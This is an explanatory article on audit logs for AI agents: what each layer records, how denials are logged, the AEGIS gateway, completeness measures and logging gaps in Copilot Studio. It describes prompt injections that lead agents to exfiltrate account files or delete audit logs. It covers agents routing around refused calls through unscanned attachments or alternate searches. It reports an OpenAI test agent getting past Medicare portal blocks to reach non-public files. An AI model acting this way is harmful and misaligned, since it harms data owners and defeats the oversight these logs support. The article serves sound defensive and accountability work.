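# Audit Logs of AI Agent Actions, Blocked Attempts, and Who Saw What and When

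## What an audit log of an agent records, and where it is written

An audit log is a chronological record of security-relevant events in a system, kept so that others can check later what happened. Banks keep them for transactions, hospitals for access to patient files, and operating systems for logins and file openings. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it act through tools. It reads files, queries databases, sends messages and runs commands, often on the authority of a person who is not watching. An agent's audit log should therefore record the actions it took, the actions it requested but was refused, and the information it received.

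Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a typical case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email for a human operator. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule, and who was responsible. Auditability is the property of a system that makes accountability possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing events from the evidence. They hold that most deployed agent systems would not make accountability possible, but they measured only six open-source projects, which is too few to show how common the problem is.

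### The older purpose of audit

Computer security auditing grew out of work on shared machines. In 1967, a task force under the US Defense Science Board began to study how to protect classified information on computers that many people used remotely. Later work led to the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which the US Department of Defense (1985) issued as a standard. Under its accountability requirement, a trusted system must keep and protect audit information so that investigators can trace actions affecting security to the responsible party. Systems rated C2 or higher must be able to keep a trail of accesses to the objects they protect. Each entry records the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. When a user opens a file, the entry also names the file.

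The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) says an audit trail should let reviewers study patterns of access, discover repeated attempts to bypass protections, and notice when someone uses privileges greater than their own. The trail should also deter attempts by people who know about it, and help assess the damage when one succeeds. An auditor should be able to search it by person or by object, for example, to find every time John used the system or every time anyone opened the nuclear reactor file.

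This design assumes that content reaches a user when the user opens a named object. That assumption often fails with agents, and it can fail even in an ordinary office task.

### An example: the customer letter

In a hypothetical example, a sales clerk named Dana asks an agent to write to a customer. Her company routes the agent's tool requests through a gateway, which allows, denies or holds each one.

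| Time | What the agent requests | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A search for background material | The search returns snippets from three files, one of them the payroll sheet |
| 09:01 | To open the payroll sheet | The gateway denies the request |
| 09:02 | To read customer records | The database returns 40 rows |
| 09:03 | To send an email to an outside address | The gateway holds the request |
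| 09:07 | Nothing new | The manager, Lee, approves the email and the mail service sends it |

The Orange Book's fields suit the event at 09:01, when they would record the time, Dana's name, the attempt to open a file, its failure, and the payroll sheet as the file. They suit the 09:00 search poorly because the agent opened none of the three files, so an entry with the minimum fields could record a successful search without naming the payroll sheet. A reader who found only the denial would conclude that the agent had been kept out of the sheet, although it had received part of it a minute earlier.

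### The agent loop

The software around the model is the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it as all the code that executes between model calls, and regard it as the place where audit evidence comes into being or disappears. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does its work. With a gateway added, the read at 09:02 would go like this:

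1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text placed before the model: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, Dana's request and the history of the session. It can save a copy before sending it.
2. The harness sends the context to the model provider, the company that runs the model. The provider can record both the request and the output that the model generates.
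3. The output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here it names the database tool and the records wanted. The harness can log the call with an identifier.
4. The call goes to the gateway, which allows it and can write down the decision and the rule it applied.
5. The tool runs. The operating system of the agent's machine can record the programs it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. The target service, here the customer database, can keep its own log of the query.
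6. The result returns to the harness, which appends it to the context and queries the model again. The model now has 40 customer rows before it.

Codex sends the whole history again with each model call. A harness that works this way would send the payroll snippet from 09:00 to the provider at every later step, until something removed it from the context.

### What each point captures and misses

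The model provider receives the most complete version of the model's context, including parts the harness lacks. In Codex, OpenAI's server supplies the system message, which has the highest priority in the prompt, and returns the model's reasoning to the harness as a summary and an encrypted block. However, the provider learns about the outside world only through what the harness reports. If a tool deletes the wrong file and returns "done", the provider receives only "done". Its request log may identify the company's account without naming Dana. The provider may also keep very little of what it receives. Bolin writes that for customers who choose Zero Data Retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not their data, so it may have nothing to give an investigator.

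*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging methods run in the harness, the agent's own software, where the context is available. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, the documentation of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems, describes a commercial log of this type. The log has nine types of event, including the start and end of every tool call, with arguments and result, and each human approval or rejection. For a model call, the listed fields are only the agent, the model, the conversation thread and the number of tokens (the units in which a model reads text). An entry with 29,828 input tokens shows how much text the model was given but not what the text was, which the reader has to piece together from the tool results.

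A harness can keep more. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes a tool for experiments on agents that saves the complete context before every model call, along with the request as sent. A researcher can then read what the model was given instead of guessing from its answer, and in Dana's case such a log would include the payroll snippet.

Even this log covers only the tool call itself. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command, an instruction to the operating system, is enough to escape logging inside the harness. The log entry shows that a script ran successfully, but it may not show which other programs the script started or what they read.

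A gateway logs each request that passes through it, including those it refuses. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry for one tool call that links the session, the agent's plan, the permission token used and the version of the policy that authorised the call. The entry also contains a hash, a short fingerprint, of the context behind the decision. A gateway is the natural source for the denial at 09:01 and the hold at 09:03. However, it usually receives the request without the conversation that produced it, and Wang and colleagues note that records from such boundaries need extra work to connect them with what the agent was doing. Some traffic also bypasses the gateway. For example, Codex can use a web search tool that OpenAI's servers provide, and a search that runs there would not pass through a gateway on the company's side. Refusals also come from more than one place, because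 the restrictions that Codex puts on its own shell tool do not extend to tools from other suppliers, which must enforce their own.

The operating system registers what programs do, regardless of what the harness logs. AgentSight attaches probes to the operating system and also reads the traffic between the harness and the model where it is decrypted. In one test, a coding agent had to build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the sequence from the first fetch to the outgoing transfer. In a small trial of three tasks, each repeated three times, AgentSight caused an average slowdown of 2.9 per cent.

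An operating-system log alone shows that a process read a file, but not why. Pairing the log with the model traffic can supply the reason, but the pairing is partly inference. AgentSight links a model's output to later events by process ancestry, by matching names and addresses, and by closeness in time, with a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. In Dana's case, the operating-system log would typically show a connection to the database but not the 40 rows. It would have no record of the payroll sheet being opened at 09:01, because the gateway stopped the request first.

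The target service keeps the best record of what took effect. The database can record which rows it returned, and the mail service can record that the email left at 09:07, but neither can record a request that never arrived. The service may also misidentify the person behind a request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who asked, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. A database that recognises only the credentials will log the 09:02 read under the agent's account, with no mention of Dana.

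Joining these records into a full account requires a common identifier. In Codex, a tool call and its result share one, and Microsoft's events carry a trace identifier that follows a request from user input to response. Such an identifier helps across systems only if the gateway and the database store it too. Wang and colleagues found that few logging methods combine rich internal context with observation from outside. Fewer methods record permissions, which explain why an action could go ahead, than record inputs and outputs.

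### Audit log, transcript, trace and monitoring

A transcript is the running text of a session, with its messages, tool calls, results and any recorded reasoning. It is close to what the model saw, but Shah and Kathrotia put active approvals and an append-only audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot change. They do this because a harness cuts turns out of the session history when it rolls an agent back after a mistake, and because the agent can modify its environment and its long-term memory. The working context is even less durable. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted list of items, and an investigator who looked only at the context after that point might no longer find the 09:00 snippets.

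A debugging trace helps a developer find out why a run was slow, expensive or wrong. It divides the run into nested steps, with durations and token counts. It often doesn't need to include who approved an action, but an auditor needs that information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so rules that depended on earlier events could only flag risky types of action. With a log like that, nobody could check whether Lee approved the email before it went out.

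Live monitoring means reading events as they happen in order to intervene. The National Computer Security Center distinguished this from later review in a 1987 guide. In its lower classes, an administrator reviews the audit trail some time after the event. In class B3, the system must notify the administrator immediately once security events pass a threshold, and must act to end them if they continue. Events judged harmless can be discarded in live monitoring, but there is good reason to keep them in an audit log because, as the Center warned, it is very hard to predict which events will matter later.

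One stream of events can serve all these purposes, and Microsoft's log doubles as a trace. An audit log also needs deliberately chosen contents and protection from the parties it describes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A harness can log that the payroll snippet was in the context, but whether the snippet influenced the email is a matter of interpretation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds to this list accepted and rejected gateway events, permission checks, use of credentials and changes to memory. It describes the usual log as a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite.

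### The parts of "who saw what and when"

Put to Dana's seven minutes, the question of who saw what and when breaks into several, and no single record answers them all.

"Who" covers both the agent and its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Surapani and colleagues arrange authority in layers, from the human user to the operator that configures the agent, then the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. The agent ran the search on Dana's authority, and the company, as operator, supplied the rules and credentials. Lee's approval covered the email but not the agent's reading of the 40 rows five minutes earlier. The record must also identify which agent acted, because a company may run several and one may hand work to another.

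The model and the people involved may each see different content. The model had the payroll snippet in its context from 09:00, Dana saw only what the agent put on her screen, and the customer saw the email. A log entry that reads "search, success" doesn't show what any of them saw.

An audit log needs to record more than one time per event. The email was requested at 09:03 and took effect at 09:07. The log also needs to show how long content stays in the model's input. If the harness sends the full history with each call, the snippet that arrived at 09:00 is still in the input when the model drafts the email.

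Knowing whether the log is complete depends on coverage (whether every relevant action appears), fidelity (whether each entry keeps the fields needed to reconstruct the action), and tamper-evidence (whether later changes can be detected). If Dana's log had no entry for 09:01, the agent might never have tried to open the payroll sheet, the gateway might have failed to write the entry, or somebody might have deleted it. The other four entries could be the same in each case.

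## Blocked attempts and what a denial record shows

A blocked attempt is a tool call that an agent requested and a control stopped before it took effect. The model must have produced an actual tool call, not just written about making one. A control on the agent's side, usually a gateway, must have rejected the call, either by applying a rule or by relaying a person's refusal. The call must also have changed nothing at its target and returned nothing from it. The payroll request at 09:01 was a blocked attempt.

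### Five events that resemble a blocked attempt

People often say an agent "was refused" when something else happened. The table uses variations on Dana's session to show where each kind of event can leave a record.

| Event | Example | Gateway log | Other possible records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | The gateway denies the request for the payroll sheet | A denial | The harness, which receives the refusal as the result of the call |
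| The model declines | Dana asks for a colleague's salary and the model answers that it can't help | Nothing | The transcript and the provider's copy of the output |
| The tool was never offered | The harness gives the agent no tool that opens finance files | Nothing | The list of tools in the saved context |
| The call is held | The email waits for Lee's approval | A hold, then Lee's decision | The harness, as a pause |
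| The call fails | The database times out | An allowed call | The harness, as an error message, and sometimes the database |
| The target refuses | The database rejects the agent's credentials | An allowed call | The database's own log, and the harness, as a returned message |

When a model declines on its own, it makes no tool call, so the gateway and the database have nothing to log. The refusal is recorded only as text in the transcript. If the model considered opening the payroll sheet but decided against it before answering, the transcript may not show that either, unless the harness or the provider keeps the model's reasoning.

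The log shows even less about a tool that the harness never offers. Suppose Dana's company responds to the 09:01 denial by removing the file-opening tool. Denials for finance files would fall to zero because the agent had no way to request those files, but a manager might think it had stopped trying.

A held call can end in approval, refusal, or a timeout if nobody answers. If the gateway overwrites the hold with the final verdict, the log no longer shows that a person had to approve Dana's email.

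Errors are the easiest to misread, because a failed call may still have had an effect. The mail service could send the email but lose its connection before confirming, so the harness would log a failure even though the customer had received the message. A reviewer who counted errors as blocked attempts would wrongly conclude that nothing had left the company.

When the gateway allows a call but the target service refuses it, their logs can legitimately disagree. The gateway logs the call as allowed, while the service, such as a database, may log a denial. A company that searches only its gateway logs for denials will miss all of these refusals. Similarly, the gateway may allow a shell command that the operating system then blocks from opening a file.

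### What a decision record needs

A decision record is the log entry stating what the agent requested, which rule the gateway applied and what the gateway decided. The Orange Book's minimum fields would cover the failed file opening, but an agent's entry also needs the reason for the decision and its connection to other calls. For the denied payroll request it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
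|---|---|
| Requested action, with arguments | Open file for reading: the payroll sheet, with its full path |
| Principal | Dana, sales clerk |
| Agent | Letter-writing agent, session 118, call 2 |
| Rule and version | "Sales staff may not open finance files", version 7 |
| Verdict | Denied |
| Approver | None; the rule decided automatically |
| Time | Requested and decided at 09:01 |
| Links | Previous call: the search at 09:00. Next call: the customer records at 09:02. Later requests for the same file: none |

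Without the arguments, the entry would show only that the gateway had blocked an attempt to open a file, and a reader could not tell that the file was the payroll sheet. The rule's version matters because companies change their rules. If Dana's company relaxed the finance rule that afternoon, a reviewer who checked the denial against the current rule would think the gateway had malfunctioned. The approver field shows whether the denial was automatic or made by a person, who may have known something the rule did not cover.

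Omitting a single field from a log can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues treat a machine-checkable rule as a test that an auditor runs on the log, with three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log lacks the information to tell. If a field that the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always "undecidable", no matter how many events the log contains. For example, the rule "no email to an outside address without a manager's prior approval" requires the approver's name and the times of approval and sending. If a gateway logged managers' approvals only as "allowed", an auditor could not check the rule for any email that the company's agents had sent.

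The link to the next attempt is harder to fill in than the other fields, because that attempt has not happened yet when the denial is logged at 09:01. If nobody may edit the log afterwards, the later entry has to carry the identifier of the denied call. The gateway can match both calls to one session only if the harness passes along the session identifier. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a retry. A second request for the same file is easy to match, but a search that returns the file's contents under another name is harder to recognize. It is safer for the software to link each denial to every later call in the session and let a reviewer judge which were retries.

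### How the Aegis gateway reaches a verdict

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source gateway that makes and logs such decisions. They give the example of an agent that a user has asked to summarise customer feedback. Someone has hidden an instruction in the feedback, and it leads the model to request a database command that reads the whole table of users and then deletes the table containing the audit log. Software that only records calls as they run can't prevent this, and the call may destroy the record of itself. Aegis therefore checks each call before it runs:

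1. A small library in the agent's software intercepts any model response that contains a tool call. It sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and pauses the agent.
2. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text inside nested structures up to 32 levels deep. It stops at 10,000 pieces, and if it has to cut anything off, it marks the call as suspicious.
3. It scans the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, among them database attacks, attempts to reach files outside a permitted folder, and leaks of personal data. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't easily pass under a harmless label.
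4. It checks the call against the company's policies, which are formal descriptions of permitted arguments. A language model can draft them from plain English.
5. It returns a verdict. Calls with low or medium risk go ahead, calls that violate a policy do not, and calls with high or critical risk wait for a person.
6. It writes the decision and any human review to a signed log.

The agent stays paused during a hold. The library polls the gateway for a decision every two seconds and stops after five minutes. The reviewer can see the tool's name, the full arguments and the risks found by the scan. Lee took four minutes to decide on Dana's email, so a slightly longer meeting would have caused the hold to time out. A log should distinguish a timeout from a manager's refusal, because in a timeout nobody has looked at the email.

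The payroll request would probably pass the scan in step 3, because the patterns for sensitive files match things like password files and cloud credentials, not ordinary spreadsheets. The denial would have to come from a policy Dana's company wrote. If a language model drafted the formal version of that policy from an English sentence, the decision record should keep both, since the formal version the gateway applied may not match what the company meant.

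Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested it on. Eleven were database attacks and eleven were prompt injections, meaning text that tries to override the model's instructions. Three attacks hid text deep inside nested arguments. The extractor found it at levels 9 and 20, and at level 50 it hit its limit and marked the call as suspicious. In a separate test on 500 harmless calls, Aegis wrongly flagged six, or 1.2 per cent. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Nian and colleagues cite the same 8.3 milliseconds as evidence that checking calls in advance is practical, but their paper shares authors with *AEGIS*, so the figure still comes from one group's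 measurement.

The perfect score on attacks shows only that Aegis's patterns catch the attacks they were designed for. Yuan and colleagues curated the set from documented techniques and earlier benchmarks, and the patterns cover the same well-known families. The test doesn't measure how many attacks of other kinds would get through, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss new variants. Even if they had drawn the 48 attacks at random from real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. The set also contained no attacks in the personal-data leak category, the main risk in an email like Dana's. Aegis neither blocks nor logs calls that reach a tool without going through the library.

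The false-positive rate depends heavily on the type of work. All six mistakes came from legitimate database queries that used "or" between two conditions, which resembles a common attack. An agent that writes sales reports might run such queries all day and have a false-positive rate far above 1.2 per cent, while an agent that only reads files might have no false positives.

### Reading intent from denials

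If a gateway logs every request it refuses, the log gives some evidence of what an agent was trying to do. The target service never receives a blocked request, so the denial may be the only record of it outside the agent's own transcript. Repeated denials for the same file are worth investigating.

However, the same denial can have quite different causes. Consider four explanations for the request at 09:01:

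- Dana wanted to see her colleagues' salaries and asked the agent to look them up. This is misuse by the principal.
- The search at 09:00 returned a snippet from the payroll sheet, and the agent opened the file to see whether it contained anything useful for the letter. The plan was clumsy, but nobody intended harm.
- One of the three files contained a hidden instruction to open the payroll sheet. The intention belonged to whoever wrote the instruction, and neither Dana nor her company knew about it.
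- The sheet also lists which clerk handles which customer, and Dana is entitled to that information. The rule is too broad.

The decision record would be identical in all four cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs Dana's original request, the snippets that the search returned and the text of the rule. The first two are in the harness's records, but the gateway may never have received them. Each of the six calls that Aegis stopped by mistake matched a pattern for database attacks, so a reviewer who read only the category would count six attacks where there were none.

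A denial log also leaves out anything the agent tried to do that didn't break a rule. If the agent had put a customer's private details into the letter and no rule covered them, the gateway would have logged an allowed call. The number of denials therefore depends on the rules as well as the agent, so a company that tightens its rules will see more denials even if the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

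Allowed calls can mislead a reviewer too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, triggers a policy check, changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its work properly or got around the policy. Retries, fallbacks and approvals rarely appeared as identifiable stages of a run in the existing tools they reviewed.

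Agents often retry after a refusal because the refusal enters the model's context like any other result and can shape its next step. In one demonstration of Aegis, the agent told the user that the system had rejected the request, but it could also have asked for permission or looked for another way to get the same result. A reviewer who reads the agent's next call without the refusal is therefore missing part of the explanation for it.

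An agent that retries after a denial may be complying with the policy or evading it. Suppose the gateway stops Dana's first email because it contains the customer's account number. If the agent deletes the number and sends the rest, the policy has worked as the company intended. If the agent moves the number into an attachment that the gateway doesn't scan, it has evaded the policy. Both cases appear in the log as a denial followed by an allowed email. Telling them apart requires comparing the two messages, so the log has to keep the arguments of both the refused call and the successful one.

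In the original example, the agent read the customer records after it was denied the payroll sheet. The letter required those records anyway, so the agent seems to have given up on the sheet. Suppose it had instead run a second search, for "commission rates by clerk", which the gateway would have allowed, and received several more snippets from the sheet. Aegis can revoke an agent's access after repeated violations, but an allowed search would not count as one. A reviewer would have to read the second search together with the denial to recognise it as another route to the refused file.

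### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, a real system refused requests from an agent, but the agent still reached non-public files. In an internal OpenAI test, the agent had to research public spending on medicine. One of its sources was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal, which researchers use to get aggregate figures. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

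| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent fails to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieves public and non-public data from the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
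| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | The government's disclosure becomes public in Australia |

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "blocks" had come back telling the agent "no", and that the agent found a way around them. These refusals came from the portal and not from OpenAI's side, so a gateway between the agent and the internet would have logged the requests as allowed. If OpenAI had searched such a log for denials, it would have found nothing unusual. The evidence was in the results returned to the agent and in the agent's continued activity after receiving them.

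In an email on 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. It also offered supporting evidence. OpenAI could hardly have given such a detailed account twelve weeks after the events unless it had recorded the agent's actions and at least some of the results. In its published statements, OpenAI does not specify whether this record was a transcript, a harness log or a record of network traffic.

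For weeks, nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed what the records contained. The company found the incident in a retrospective review that it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that it reaches back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the material at around 50 petabytes and the cost at more than 500,000 US dollars a day. Up to 55 days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's internal write-up. Better logging would not have shortened that delay, because the records already existed. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to send the email, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian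 prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported.

The records also support some of OpenAI's statements better than others. The list of what the agent read rests on positive evidence. The email also says the review found "no evidence" of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, but the strength of that claim depends on how complete the records are. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* conflicts with the email by reporting that the agent had accessed some credentials. The two accounts may use the word for different things, or one of them may be wrong. An outsider would need the list of files and their contents to resolve the conflict.

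Much less is public about the Australian side. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with the suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. Neither remark establishes what the portal logged. The portal clearly issued refusals, but a system can refuse a request without recording the refusal. It may have kept no record, or kept one that nobody read, or the requests may have looked like normal research traffic. Albanese's description of the blocks could have come from OpenAI's account as easily as from the portal's own log.

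The other Australian sites show how an official account can omit blocked or failed attempts. When the government announced the breach, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent's activity at three other sites, including the Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared to be "entirely normal" and had reached only public information. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the activity at the institute "seemed consistent with public access" and so did not meet its threshold for disclosure. But according to the timeline from the tabled documents, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute shortly before it turned to Medicare.

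Both descriptions can be true, because if the agent tried to reach restricted data, failed, and left with public data, a list of what it accessed will look normal. The failed attempts matter because an intrusion at another site followed. An analyst at the institute who saw them that morning could have warned other agencies that an automated visitor was looking for restricted health data. Judging each site separately, by what the agent obtained there, hides the connection between the two events.

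In a 29 September post quoted by Smalley and Greig, OpenAI said that it had since cut off live internet access in these research environments and now supplies web pages from stored copies. An agent that tries to reach the live internet should therefore meet a restriction on OpenAI's side, where the company can log the attempt. OpenAI also said that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Kwon told the hearing that an alarm now goes off when a model in training uses the internet in a way it isn't meant to, and that this had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This case supports the claim of faster detection, but the evidence is OpenAI's own testimony, and it also means that another intrusion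 took place.

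## Why audit logs are incomplete, and what a missing record proves

OpenAI found "no evidence" that its agent reached patient-level records. As with any log search that finds nothing, a reviewer then faces the question of how likely the log would be to show the event if it had occurred.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues measure the completeness of a log with two numbers. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

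coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Fidelity is the average share of necessary fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. The necessary fields are the smallest set that would let an auditor reconstruct what the action did.

Dana's session had five relevant events. If the log records four of them but omits the denied payroll request, coverage is 80 per cent. Suppose each entry needs four fields: the tool, its arguments, the result and the time. If the search entry has only the tool and the time, and the other three entries are complete, fidelity is the average of 50, 100, 100 and 100 per cent, or 87.5 per cent. The missing payroll request doesn't lower this figure, because fidelity counts only recorded actions. A log with five entries that each said only "tool called" would have full coverage but almost no fidelity.

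Both numbers depend on which actions the company considers relevant. If it decides that searches don't matter, its coverage can rise without any change to the log. No one can calculate coverage from the log alone, because the total includes actions that left no entry. Someone has to compare the log with a second record, or perform known actions and check whether they appear.

### The five conditions for an audit

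Coverage and fidelity together are the first of five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for an audit. They derive the conditions from the parts of a complete verdict: an action, its context, a finding on whether the action broke a rule, the responsible party, and a guarantee that the record is genuine.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What it requires in Dana's session |
|---|---|---|
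| Action recoverability | What happened? | An entry for the 09:02 read with the query and the rows it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Entries showing that the gateway held the email before Lee approved it |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Enough fields to test the company's rules on finance files and outside email |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A chain from the database query through the agent to Dana |
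| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection that would expose a later change to the 09:01 entry |

Lifecycle coverage describes how fully a log records the phases of a run, such as a retry or a wait for approval. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases that the log shows and the amount of activity in the missing ones. The share alone can mislead, because a log that shows nine phases out of ten may lack a single step or a thousand.

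Integrity supports the other four conditions, because an auditor can't rely on entries that somebody may have altered. An auditor also can't check a rule unless the log includes the relevant actions and phases. Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works against the five conditions and judged that none met all of them, and that lifecycle coverage and integrity were the most neglected. They call a run auditable when each measure reaches a threshold that the company sets, but give no guidance on where to set it. They also haven't tested all five conditions together on one deployed system.

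### One missing field can defeat a whole class of rules

A rule is undecidable if every relevant log entry lacks a field that the rule needs, as when a gateway never logs who approved an email. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. The proof is that deciding the rule requires the missing field, and more entries in the same format will lack it too.

The software library ai-tool-guard checks an agent's tool calls against rules. In its documentation, *Complete Audit Trail* describes a decision record with fields for the tool's name, the verdict, the rules that matched, the risk level and details about the user, but none for the tool's arguments. Suppose Dana's company used this format and had a rule that the agent may read records only for the customer it is writing to. The log would show that the agent called the database tool but not whose records it requested, so no number of entries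 could show whether the agent had ever broken the rule. The same is true of every rule that allows some uses of a tool and forbids others based on the file, recipient or number of rows.

Nian and colleagues say their result is not deep. It is best applied to cases where the missing field could change the answer. For example, if a rule requires approval for outside emails, an email to a coworker complies whether or not the log has a field for the approver. The proposition would still class that case as undecidable if the rule's list of required fields includes the approver and the log has no such field. Even a format with every necessary field doesn't guarantee a decision, because an entry may leave one blank.

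Later analysis can't restore a field that left no trace anywhere. Nian and colleagues tested a partial remedy for lost authorship, which hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. With every agent identifier stripped out, agent-level attribution was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for the alternatives. Even a perfect version would show which agent wrote a leaked email, but not which files that agent had read.

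### Where a record can disappear

Between the event and the person who reads about it, a record passes through several stages. For the database read at 09:02, they would look like this:

| Stage | How the record disappears | What sign may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | No code writes an entry for this kind of action | None in the log |
| Selection | A filter or sampling rule leaves the entry out | The rule, if the company kept old versions |
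| Buffering | Entries arrive faster than the system can store them | A count of lost records |
| Writing | The machine crashes or the disk fills up | A crash report or disk warning |
| Delivery | The logging service never passes the entry on | A mismatch with another record, such as a bill |
| Retention | The company deletes the entry to save money or because its time is up | The retention setting |
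| Reading | The search skips the entry or looks in the wrong log | The entry itself |

The first stage is the most dangerous for a reviewer, because a log that never received an entry looks exactly like a log from a day when nothing happened.

### Missing events in Copilot Studio

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build and manage their own agents. Microsoft's documentation lists the administrative changes that the Microsoft 365 audit log should record, and says this logging is on by default for every customer. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that four of these changes left no record. She did the work at Datadog, a monitoring company that sells ways to detect such changes.

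In late August 2025, Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the log showed only two kinds of entry related to Copilot Studio. It still showed only those two after 24 hours, the time usually allowed for delayed entries. The researchers repeated the test a few days later and reported the gap to Microsoft on 2 September.

| Change to an agent | August and September 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 to March 2026 |
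|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Not logged | Logged | Unreliable |
| Settings of App Insights, which can log conversations | Not logged | Logged | Unreliable |
| Sharing with other users | Not logged | Logged | No new fault reported |
| Publishing a new version | Not logged | Logged | No new fault reported |

Knowles describes how an attacker with editing rights could have removed the login requirement from a company's agent, switched off its detailed conversation log, and published the new version. The attacker could then have questioned the agent from outside as an anonymous user and extracted its data. None of the three changes would have left an entry, and neither would the conversation, because Microsoft's separate record of conversations requires a logged-in user. The entries for removing the login and switching off the conversation log became unreliable again in November.

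The evidence for the first gap is strong, since Microsoft reproduced it, rated it "Important" and fixed it. The evidence for the second comes from Datadog alone. Microsoft worked on another fix, and in January 2026 one of the two events sometimes began to appear. In March, Microsoft said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. An intermittent fault is harder to notice than a total one, because an administrator who sees a few entries will assume the logging works.

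Customers investigating the period before the fix can still search for sign-ins to Copilot Studio, which show who could have changed an agent but not what they changed.

### Agent products and the enterprise log

Vendors sometimes state openly that their customers' logs do not cover a product. Until recently, this was true of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* told customers that audit logs, data exports and the Compliance API, an interface for retrieving records of use, did not capture Cowork activity. It advised them not to enable Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail.

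That exclusion is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, customers on the Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of sessions in Cowork and in the coding agent Claude Code, including prompts, responses and the content of tool calls. The feature is in beta and still leaves out Claude Code on the web, Claude Code used through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions run on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. A company whose programmers use both the desktop and web versions would therefore get only some of their sessions.

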